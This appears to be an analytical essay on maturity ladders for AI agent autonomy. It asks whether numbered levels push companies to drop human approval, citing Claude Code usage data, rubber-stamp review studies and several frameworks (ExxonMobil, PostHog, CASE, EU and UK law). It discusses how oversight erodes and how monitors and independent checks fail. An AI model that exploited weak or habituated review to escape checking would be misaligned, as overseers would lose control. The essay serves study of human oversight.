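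Bamberger (1997), in *essence of cmm*, describes applying the CMM's practices with clients while ignoring levels and ratings, which were often "more harmful than useful". By 1999 Bach agreed that the CMM was useful as a list of issues to address. These are two practitioners' opinions, but they suggest a company can benefit from a model's advice without giving itself a level.

Bach also objected that the CMM's success stories might only show what happens when people work together on anything, since nobody had compared it with alternatives under controlled conditions. The same objection applies to level envy, because a company that wasted money on reaching level 3 might have wasted it on another management program if the CMM hadn't existed.

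### What is known about maturity models in use

There is little evidence that reaching a higher level improves a company's results. Thordsen and Bick (2023), in *A decade of digital maturity models*, reviewed 64 publications on models that rate a company's use of digital technology. Nine of the publications claim to have evidence linking higher maturity to better business performance. Most of the nine come from consulting firms, though the review gives the number as five in one place and six in another. Thordsen and Bick found only one academic paper with concrete data, a study of 346 very small and small Brazilian companies in which digital maturity was correlated with revenue and innovation.

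The consultants report larger effects. In one study of 184 publicly traded companies, those at the highest level were on average 26% more profitable than their industry competitors, but Thordsen and Bick found the study's methods too opaque to check. Even if the figure is right, profitable companies can afford more technology, so the higher profits may have come before the technology.

Such studies compare companies at different levels but don't show whether a company changes because it uses a model. Sucky writes in the preface to Felch that no empirical evidence so far shows that using one improves results. According to Thordsen and Bick, supporters argue that a maturity assessment starts a structured discussion among executives, changes their behavior and strengthens their commitment. If supporters are right, a ladder with no human review at the top could influence executives just as much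 as one that ranks strong controls highest.

People can react only to maturity models they know. Felch, Asdecker and Sucky surveyed 165 people in 2018 for *Maturity Models in the Age of Industry 4.0*. Most worked at large European companies, and only 38% had heard of or used any maturity model. Of the 32 who had used one, 75% wanted a path for development, 72% wanted to know where they stood, and only 22% wanted to compare themselves with other organizations. These users seem to have cared more about the numbered order than about rivalry, though the group is small and people may not like to admit envying their competitors.

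The respondents rated applying a model quickly as more important (4.1 out of 5) than whether anyone had validated it (3.7), which may help explain why poorly tested ladders find users. About half of those who knew of models for digital manufacturing worked at organizations that used a custom one, and most of these organizations had developed it themselves. A company that writes its own ladder can put whatever its managers already want at the top, so the ladder is more likely to justify their plans than to cause them.

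*Ten Misunderstandings about Maturity Models* (Andersen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) defends these models against critics who want proof that their predictions are accurate. Andersen and colleagues, who designed some of the most cited models for digital government, argue that a model is a practical aid for people facing a difficult change, not an exact forecast. They think models help most when a technology is new and organizations have few examples to learn from, but concede that recommendations at that stage are highly speculative.

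This is a reasonable answer to someone who expects a forecast, but it makes the possibility of harm more serious. Managers with few examples to learn from, including those at many companies now adopting AI agents, have little reason to doubt a ladder, so it may influence them most when its designers know least. Andersen and colleagues also list the criticism that governments may chase a benchmark instead of meeting their real needs. They reply that maturity is relative and fluid, but that doesn't prevent a minister from chasing a higher rank.

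### Cost, defaults and better models

Companies have reasons to reduce human approval even if they have never seen a ladder. Suppose an agent writes a report for $10 and an employee spends $40 worth of time checking it. If the agent's price falls to $1, the total falls only from $50 to $41, of which $40 is for the check. Review then becomes the obvious place to save money, even though it costs no more than before.

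Reviewers can also slow the work down. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic's customers, describes oversight as the bottleneck once an agent works for hours or several sessions run at once. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Anthropic wants customers to use auto mode, but both are plausible reasons for reducing human review, and neither involves a ladder.

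Claude Code users were already reducing approvals themselves. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without approval as of June 2026. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. Garner Health, a customer, made it the default for all 550 of its employees. On a ladder that counts approvals, these employees moved up because their employer changed a setting. A vendor can move many customers up this way, including some who have never heard of maturity levels.

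More capable models are another likely cause, but they don't seem to explain everything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of these stretches lasted less than about 45 seconds. The length that only one in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed.

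Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with people stepping in less because the agent needs less help. But Anthropic believes its models could handle more autonomy than users generally give them. If capability doesn't fully determine how much autonomy people allow, a ladder could affect their choice, though so could a default setting or a manager's instructions.

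### What users do as they gain experience

In the same study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

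Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), which fits a move from approval to monitoring. But 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Anthropic's figures on Claude Code users don't show that experience by itself causes people to stop approving actions. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default, so some users may have needed time to find the setting they preferred.

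Experience may also lead to habit instead of well-founded trust. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of more than 11,000 code reviews involving AI agents. As people used the agents for longer, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the number of comments on the code fell by 22%. Better code could explain part of this, since it needs fewer comments. But if reviewers were paying less attention, their oversight was weakening even though every approval step remained in place.

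Anthropic's figures show that automatic approval becomes more common with use, so a company that moves up a level after a year with an agent may only be doing what other experienced users do. The figures don't record whether any of these users had seen a ladder.

### Planned levels and achieved levels

Companies often set targets well above their current level. Most telecom operators want to reach level 4 or above by 2030, but most are still below level 3 overall.

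Many operators chose a level on the telecom ladder that few had reached, which would be surprising if the ladder only described current practice. The ladder seems at least to have given them a common target. But operators also want to save labor and repair faults faster, and might have planned the same automation without numbered levels. Surveys that ask about plans in terms of levels can't show whether they would have.

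It would be more useful to ask companies which decisions they intend to leave to machines, why, and how they will check those decisions. If a company answered "to reach level 4", that would be some evidence that the ladder influenced it, whereas a company that answered "to cut repair times" might have reached the same level without the ladder.

### What each case supports

The evidence on the main cases differs in strength:

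- **The CMM:** It provides the best evidence of causation, because buyers required levels and suppliers built processes, or bought ratings, to satisfy them.
- **Driving:** The SAE levels mostly describe and advertise what carmakers build, since many companies skipped levels and "Level 2+" changed nothing about the driver's duties.
- **Telecoms:** China Mobile's headquarters set annual level targets, which makes some causal effect likely, but the expected savings were a strong reason to automate anyway.
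- **StrongDM:** Its team banned human review about six months before Shapiro published the levels, so the ladder could only record the practice or help justify it later.

The strongest evidence that a ladder changed behavior concerns a model that required more checking. The ladder can't have been the cause in the clearest example of a team removing human review. Telecoms is the most worrying case because operators have official targets on a scale whose higher levels leave fewer decisions to people.

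### How to test the effect

Comparing companies that use ladders with companies that don't would give a misleading answer, because managers who already want more autonomy are more likely to choose a ladder that recommends it. An experiment could avoid this by giving managers the same agent and changing only how the options are presented:

1. Researchers recruit managers who are responsible for payments and give them the agent's error rate, the cost of human review and the likely loss from a mistake.
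2. Every manager chooses among the same five ways of supervising the agent, from approving each payment to checking nothing.
3. Half the managers, chosen at random, see the options as maturity levels 1 to 5. The others see the same descriptions in random order, without numbers or the word "maturity".
4. Within each half, some managers decide about small refunds, for which approval costs more than it saves, and others about large supplier payments, for which it is worth keeping.
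5. The researchers record each manager's choice and how much the manager would spend on later audits.

If the numbered version led more managers to drop approval only for refunds, the ladder would be helping them save money. If more managers also dropped approval for supplier payments, the ladder would be causing them to give up oversight they should have kept. A third group could see numbered "settings" instead of maturity levels, which would help show whether the effect came from the order or from the claim that higher levels are better.

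Suppose 40% of managers would drop approval without the numbers and 50% with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, each group would need about (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² = 384 managers. With two presentations and two kinds of payment, the experiment would have four groups and need roughly 1,500 managers. That is a lot of managers to recruit, but each would spend only a few minutes on the experiment.

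The research on maturity models described above doesn't show whether numbered levels change what adopters do, because none of it compares decisions made with and without them. Felch and colleagues asked people why they used maturity models, and the evidence that Thordsen and Bick discuss relates companies' levels to their business results.

Managers in such an experiment would risk nothing and have no rivals or customers to impress, so a small effect wouldn't rule out a larger one in real companies. A vendor could run a more realistic version by giving some customers a numbered settings screen and others an unnumbered one, then comparing approvals, audits and losses over several months. It should assign whole companies at random, since colleagues talk to one another. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* already provides some of the data, combining records of Claude Code's activity with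 productivity figures from GitHub. But the vendor would also need to plant known errors, because productivity can rise while reviewers miss more mistakes.

Purchasing departments could test whether their own requirements change what suppliers do. A large buyer could ask a random half of its new suppliers to report a maturity level and the other half to describe how they check their agents' work. A year later, it could compare how many people each group still had checking that work and how many planted errors those people caught.

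## Ladder designs that keep oversight separate from autonomy

A company has less reason to drop a useful approval step if dropping it doesn't raise its maturity level. Some designers have therefore rated oversight and autonomy separately, and some lawmakers have set supervision duties without ranking anything. Most of these designs are still proposals, but ExxonMobil has used one to limit two AI systems it runs.

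### Control on its own axis

Shneiderman replaces the single line from human control to automation with a grid that has automation on the horizontal axis and human control on the vertical one. A design can then become more automated without reducing human control. A surgical robot, for instance, is highly automated, yet it lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs.

| | Low automation | High automation |
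|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Surgical robots, complex and poorly understood tasks |
| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers |

The usual goal is the upper right, but there are exceptions. An airbag belongs at the lower right because it has to open before anyone could approve it. Its makers have to compensate with careful design, extensive testing and monitoring of the devices in use. Playing the piano is another exception, because people who play want to do it themselves. A task's position can also change as engineers standardize the conditions around it, as they did with elevator shafts.

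Shneiderman marks danger zones at the edges of the grid. The Boeing 737 MAX had too much automation. Its flight-control software depended on a single sensor, the manual didn't mention the software, and nobody had trained the pilots to override it. But people can also have too much control. Airliners prevent pilots from reversing the engines' thrust until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. So the grid doesn't simply replace a ladder of automation with a ladder of human control.

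Neither axis of the grid has units, so two managers could place the same agent in different quadrants, and Shneiderman offers no procedure for settling the disagreement. The 737 MAX is easy to place after two crashes, but its designers believed that the software couldn't fail and would presumably have put it in a safer quadrant. The grid also doesn't distinguish having an override from using it. It is most useful early in a design, as a reminder to engineers that they can add automation and controls together. The examples illustrate that idea but don't test it.

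### Permission apart from ability

ExxonMobil's framework, described in *Separating Capability from Permission*, gives each system one number for what it can do and another for what the company allows it to do. Companies already treat their staff this way. For example, an experienced buyer may be able to sign a large contract but still need a director's approval.

| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
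|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognizes patterns when someone calls it | Does one small task each time a person asks |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help with decisions | Gives advice, and people act on it |
| 3 | Completes a task that a person defines | Acts under supervision |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval of single actions |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation for long periods | Makes decisions under policies that people set beforehand |

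ExxonMobil also has informal names for the allowed levels, from "hands on" at A1 through "eyes on" at A3 to "mind off" at A5. It expects most of its agents to stay between A1 and A3. Reviewers assign the two numbers in this order:

1. They rate the capability of the whole system, because several simple agents may do together what none could do alone. This sets an upper limit, so a C4 system can't go above A4.
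2. They ask whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible harm, whether people can undo the system's actions, and who would answer for a failure.
3. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower allowed level, down to A1.
4. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

The framework's best example is an agent that repairs gaps in the data from sensors on drilling equipment. Asked to "find and fix data gaps", it locates the gaps, reads the logs to find the cause, and starts a job that fills in the missing data. ExxonMobil rates it C4 but allows only A3, because a careless repair job could corrupt data that depends on the data being repaired, or waste a lot of computing power. A person therefore watches the results, approves consequential actions and can reverse them. Without reassessing what the agent can do, the company could also run it at A2, where it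 would only recommend repairs.

ExxonMobil's second example is an assistant for engineers who review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It is at C3 for capability and A2 for permission, because nobody can check its conclusions against a known right answer, and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

Both examples are real systems, which most designs lack. But *Separating Capability from Permission* gives no error rates or incidents for either one, and no comparison with the same systems under ordinary rules, so its conclusion that they demonstrate the framework's effectiveness is too strong. The examples show that reviewers can use the two numbers to justify a restriction, but ExxonMobil might have imposed the same restrictions without them. The argument that repairs are reversible is also weaker than it looks because, according to the paper,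 a bad repair can silently lower data quality, and people won't reverse a problem they haven't noticed.

Level A3 covers quite different kinds of supervision. An agent qualifies if a person approves its actions, or if it acts without approval but the company can reverse the action or limit the damage. The allowed levels still run upward. The paper calls the gap between C4 and A3 a deliberate choice, not a deficiency, but it also describes how a company can build confidence at A2 and then "advance" to A3.

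### Limits that depend on the task

Programmers at PostHog, which makes product analytics software, decide how much to delegate to an agent without rating the agent. *How much can you delegate to agents?* (Yoon, 2026) describes a rule based on whether the agent's work is easy to check and whether a mistake is easy to undo.

| | Costly to undo | Cheap to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to check | Level 0: the agent only assists | Level 1: a person reviews the work |
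| Easy to check | Level 2: the agent does the work, behind a final safety check | Level 3: the agent works alone |

One PostHog programmer had to change an assumption built into every feature flag, a switch that customers use to turn part of their product on or off. No automatic search could find every place the assumption mattered, and a mistake would have reached live customers. The programmer made the central change by hand and gave agents the easier job of copying it into the company's tools for several programming languages. Another programmer had an agent rewrite the software that interprets database queries. That programmer barely read the new code, because an automatic reference could check the results. Every query at PostHog passes through that software, so the company ran the new version alongside the old one before switching over in stages.

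In these examples, the rule sets different limits within one project, which a single level for a team or an agent can't do. The rule also gives a company a reason to improve its checks, since better tests or a way to undo mistakes would raise the limit. A company can climb an ordinary autonomy ladder without making either improvement.

Yoon's claim that the answer has nothing to do with the model is too strong, because a more reliable agent needs less checking. The two questions also leave out how large a loss could be and whether someone might deliberately deceive the agent. Yoon also presents moving up the levels as desirable, following the lower ones with advice on how to "level up" and writing that everything is accelerating towards level 3. The advice at level 2 includes having rules in the software give final approval instead of a programmer.

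Osmani puts on separate axes two things that Yegge's ladder for programmers combines. "Agency" is how far a person trusts one agent to work alone, and "orchestration" is how many agents the person can coordinate. Someone who runs ten agents and approves each one's actions is low on agency and high on orchestration. Someone who lets a single agent pursue a goal overnight is the reverse. Neither axis measures oversight directly, but a manager can see which one has changed. Osmani also asks what verification makes a given level defensible, which Yegge's stages don't cover.

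However, Osmani then combines both axes into six levels and calls the result "a single steady climb". Osmani seems to have chosen a ladder because it is easier to explain, despite having just argued that these abilities don't fit on one line.

#### Five criteria for security work

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a more detailed rule for software security. The rule sets the highest level of autonomy for each action based on how much harm the action could do, whether people can undo it, how quickly someone has to decide, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence what the agent sees.

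| Highest level | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4: people learn of the action later, if at all | Harm is small, reversal is automatic and fast, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence | Removing duplicate security alerts |
| 3: the machine acts within limits; people can veto and audit a sample | People can undo or check the action but couldn't decide in time, or it fails only one condition for level 4 | Blocking a suspicious connection for a fixed period |
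| 2: a person approves each action | Harm is serious or hard to undo, and there is time for a proper review | Changing the code that controls logins |
| 1: the machine only advises | No good independent check exists, and harm is serious or attackers have influence | Interpreting odd behavior in a control system |

At level 0 a person does the work. Some decisions always stay with people, including changes to the limits. The rule can give the same activity different levels in different situations. An agent may attack an isolated copy of a system at level 3, but it needs approval for each attack on the live system. Cutting a computer off from the network is level 3 if the company has tested a way to restore it automatically, and level 2 otherwise.

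Ghanem also proposes a measure of whether a check is really independent, because two AI models with similar training may miss the same faults:

ratio = share of outputs that are wrong and pass the check ÷ (share that are wrong × share of unrelated errors the checker misses)

Suppose 10% of an agent's programs contain a flaw, and the checker misses 20% of flaws that other people planted. If the agent and the checker fail independently, 2% of all programs should be flawed and still pass. If the checker misses half of the agent's own flaws, the actual rate is 5%, and the ratio of actual to expected is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. A ratio near 1 indicates that the check is independent. The same measure works for human reviewers, who may lose their independence if they read the machine's recommendation before forming a view. Ghanem therefore wants people at level 2 to reach their own judgment first.

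Ghanem argues that unsupervised machines can do useful security work, citing a 2025 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced acceptable repairs for 68% of those. This is good evidence for letting machines search for flaws in a closed environment, but the contest didn't use the five criteria, and nobody has yet tested those criteria in a company. Each organization also sets its own thresholds for "high" and "low", so one that wants more autonomy can choose generous ones, although a named person has to record and answer for them.

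### Scores for oversight itself

Supervision can have its own scale. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which proposes a "health check" for organizations, rates their human oversight on five levels. At the lowest level, people accept the AI's output without systematic review. At level 3, the current default among the organizations studied, people review the output before it leads to action. At level 4, they monitor the AI and step in only in exceptional cases. At the top level, they set goals and limits while the AI works with limited supervision.

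The health check calls its levels analytical categories, not maturity stages. Yet above level 3, its oversight scale ranks autonomy, because the score rises as people do less. One organization's rule that a person must always review the output is the clearest example of level 4 for governance but fits only level 3 for oversight.

*The CASE Framework* instead asks whether the people supervising agents can keep up. Its condition is:

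human capacity × amplification ≥ variety of agent behavior

"Amplification" is whatever lets one person supervise more, such as software that sorts cases by urgency or summarizes them. The condition has to hold at the busiest moment, not just on average, and under the framework, a shortfall is a reason to block deployment. In a simplified example, suppose agents produce 600 unusual cases in their busiest hour and four employees can judge 15 each, or 60 in total. The software would have to multiply their capacity by ten. If it can't, the company needs more staff or fewer agents.

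Progress in one area can also weaken another. If releasing new agents becomes easier, a company will probably run more of them, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents. Going from ten agents to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Supervision that was adequate for ten may fail for twenty, even if each agent works as well as before.

CASE scores four areas from 0 to 1: control of individual agents, monitoring of how agents affect one another, human supervision, and day-to-day operation. It then combines them so that the weakest counts most:

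overall score = 0.6 × lowest score + 0.4 × average score

Under CASE, a company with scores of 0.75, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 has an average of 0.56 but an overall score of only 0.375, which puts it at level 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Raising the first score to 1 brings the overall score to 0.40, still level 1. Raising the 0.25 to 0.50 improves the average by the same amount but brings the overall score to 0.55, which is level 2. A company with perfect scores except for a zero in human supervision would get 0.30, also level 1, because CASE builds the weakness into the overall score. Microsoft's model keeps its ratings separate to avoid hiding such a weakness.

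However, CASE can reward paperwork. Assessors count how many mechanisms a company has from a list that includes approval gates and stop switches, and they treat undocumented mechanisms as absent. A careful team with few records could therefore score zero, while a less careful one could reach 0.50 with good documents and figures on how widely it uses each mechanism. The criteria require drills only from a score of 0.75 and measurements of how well the mechanisms work only at 1.

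At the framework's top level, "humans govern envelopes, not instances", meaning that people set the limits and no longer look at individual cases. The framework also counts manual oversight as "toil" and sets targets for reducing it. This makes sense if better tools replace the manual work, but software that sorts cases badly could also appear to increase supervisors' capacity, because fewer problems would reach them.

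The framework's designers used public documents to score AI deployments at 35 companies, and rated them all at level 0. None of the companies had published evidence of monitoring how its agents affect one another. Since companies rarely publish such details, the scores reflect what they disclose more than how well they supervise their agents. The designers acknowledge that the framework has yet to be used independently across several organizations.

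The Cloud Security Alliance wants autonomy levels for boards and insurers. If each level were reported with a separate oversight score, they could also see whether anyone can supervise the agent.

### Legal categories and minimum duties

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 classifies self-driving features without numbered levels. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is watching it or the road in order to intervene immediately. The government can authorize two kinds of feature. With a "user-in-charge" feature, a person in the car must take over when the car signals, but generally isn't liable for how it drives until then. With a "no-user-in-charge" feature, nobody in the car has that duty, and a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the trip.

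The categories identify who is responsible, which critics of the SAE levels also wanted descriptions of operating conditions to do. Neither category outranks the other, and a company can't claim to be halfway between them. The Act also allows the government to reserve certain marketing terms for authorized vehicles, so companies can't use them to make a driver-assistance system sound more independent than it is.

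A drawback of this sharp legal line is that a carmaker gets no credit under the Act for helping drivers who still have to watch the road. The operator's duty to deal with problems is useful only if the licensing rules require enough staff and a quick response. As of 2025, the government planned to have the whole scheme in force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how it works in full.

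The European Union's AI Act sets minimum duties instead. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice faults, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so more autonomy can call for stronger oversight.

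Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, where at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this check for police and border work. For all other systems, the provider has to judge what oversight is "appropriate and proportionate". This flexibility suits very different systems, but a provider could still appear to comply by adding an override button that nobody has time to use.

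These duties do not apply yet. According to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they will start to apply on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the law lists by area, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed both dates partly because technical standards weren't ready. *The CASE Framework* still gives August 2026, the date before the postponement.

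The duties also cover fewer systems than their wording might suggest. The Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator, explains that a system's use must match both a listed area and a listed purpose. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. An agent that pays a company's suppliers probably wouldn't count, so Article 14 would not stop the company from removing human approval of the payments.

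### One invoice agent under each design

Suppose such an agent reads invoices, matches each one with the purchase order and the delivery record, and pays. Its abilities stay the same under three arrangements:

- **Approved:** A clerk approves every payment.
- **Removed:** The agent pays immediately and nobody checks afterwards, although the company keeps its logs and a stop switch.
- **Replaced:** The agent pays without approval, but each payment waits for a day. Staff audit a random 5% during that time and can cancel any payment.

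The ratings below apply the published criteria to this invented agent, assuming that matching the documents is a good independent check, that a completed payment is hard to recover, and that a fraudster could send a false invoice.

| Rating | Approved | Removed | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's autonomic level | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Human control on the two-axis grid | High | Low | High |
| Oversight level in the health check | 3 | 1 | 4 |
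| ExxonMobil capability | C4 | C4 | C4 |
| ExxonMobil allowed autonomy | A3 | A4 | A3 |
| PostHog's limit for the task | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Security criteria, large payments | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Security criteria, small payments | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| CASE score for supervision | 0.25 | Below 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TrustX risk tier | 3 | 3 | 3 |

IBM's ladder gives the company a higher level for ending the approvals, whether or not anything replaces them. ExxonMobil's allowed level stays at A3 while the one-day wait is in place, because the wait makes payments reversible. It rises to A4 only in the "removed" case, and reviewers would then have to justify that level, so a higher level means more scrutiny.

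The PostHog rule and the security criteria set limits, so removing the clerk doesn't change them. It would only put the company over its limit of 2. Once payments can wait, PostHog's rule would let the agent work alone. The security criteria would still require approval for large payments, because the possible loss is serious and an attacker could influence the invoices, and PostHog's two questions don't cover either risk.

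The CASE score depends on an assessor accepting the clerk as an approval gate. The clerk, the logs and the stop switch are then three of the nine mechanisms for human supervision, enough for a score of 0.25. Removing the clerk leaves two, and adding the ability to cancel payments brings the number back to three.

The last row comes from the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest risk tier, so averaging can't hide a serious danger. An agent with full authority to carry out transactions gets a 3 for that alone, so it stays in the highest tier even if the company changes the approvals. Its separate autonomy score would rise from 1 to 3 if the company removed the approvals, or to 2 if it replaced them. This is a cautious way to decide which agents need strict controls, but the tier doesn't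 show whether the company has improved or weakened those controls.

None of these ratings measures how many wrong payments people stop. If auditors catch 60% of the errors they examine, a 5% sample stops 3% of all wrong payments. A clerk who catches even 13.6% of errors, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, stops more than four times as many. Yet the health check ranks the "replaced" arrangement above approval, and ExxonMobil's levels and the CASE score treat the two as equal. The random audit mainly measures the error rate. To stop more wrong payments during the one-day wait, staff would have to check the riskiest payments.

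Ghanem comes closest to measuring this, by asking companies to plant faults regularly and record how many each reviewer catches without help. A company could report that figure beside any of the levels in the table.

### What it takes to use them

Separate ratings require more judgments. ExxonMobil chose five levels for each of its scales because engineers, lawyers and risk managers all have to use them. Since capability limits permission, its reviewers choose from 15 combinations. The security criteria require five answers for every type of action, TrustX requires twelve scores for every agent, and a CASE assessor has to look for 36 mechanisms. The Defense Science Board's alternative to military autonomy levels had the same drawback.

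More judgments also give assessors more chances to disagree. CASE has two people score a company independently and review the evidence together if their scores differ by more than one step. The procedure is sensible, but it doesn't show how often assessors would agree about a real company. ExxonMobil lists variation between reviewers' ratings as future work.

Managers may still reduce several ratings to one, as Osmani did with agency and orchestration. If a sales presentation shows only allowed autonomy, A4 will look better than A3. A company could reduce that risk by writing "up to A3", which makes the number a limit, and by treating downward moves as routine. ExxonMobil's framework allows an agent to go back from A3 to A2 when conditions change, but the company has not described a case where this happened.
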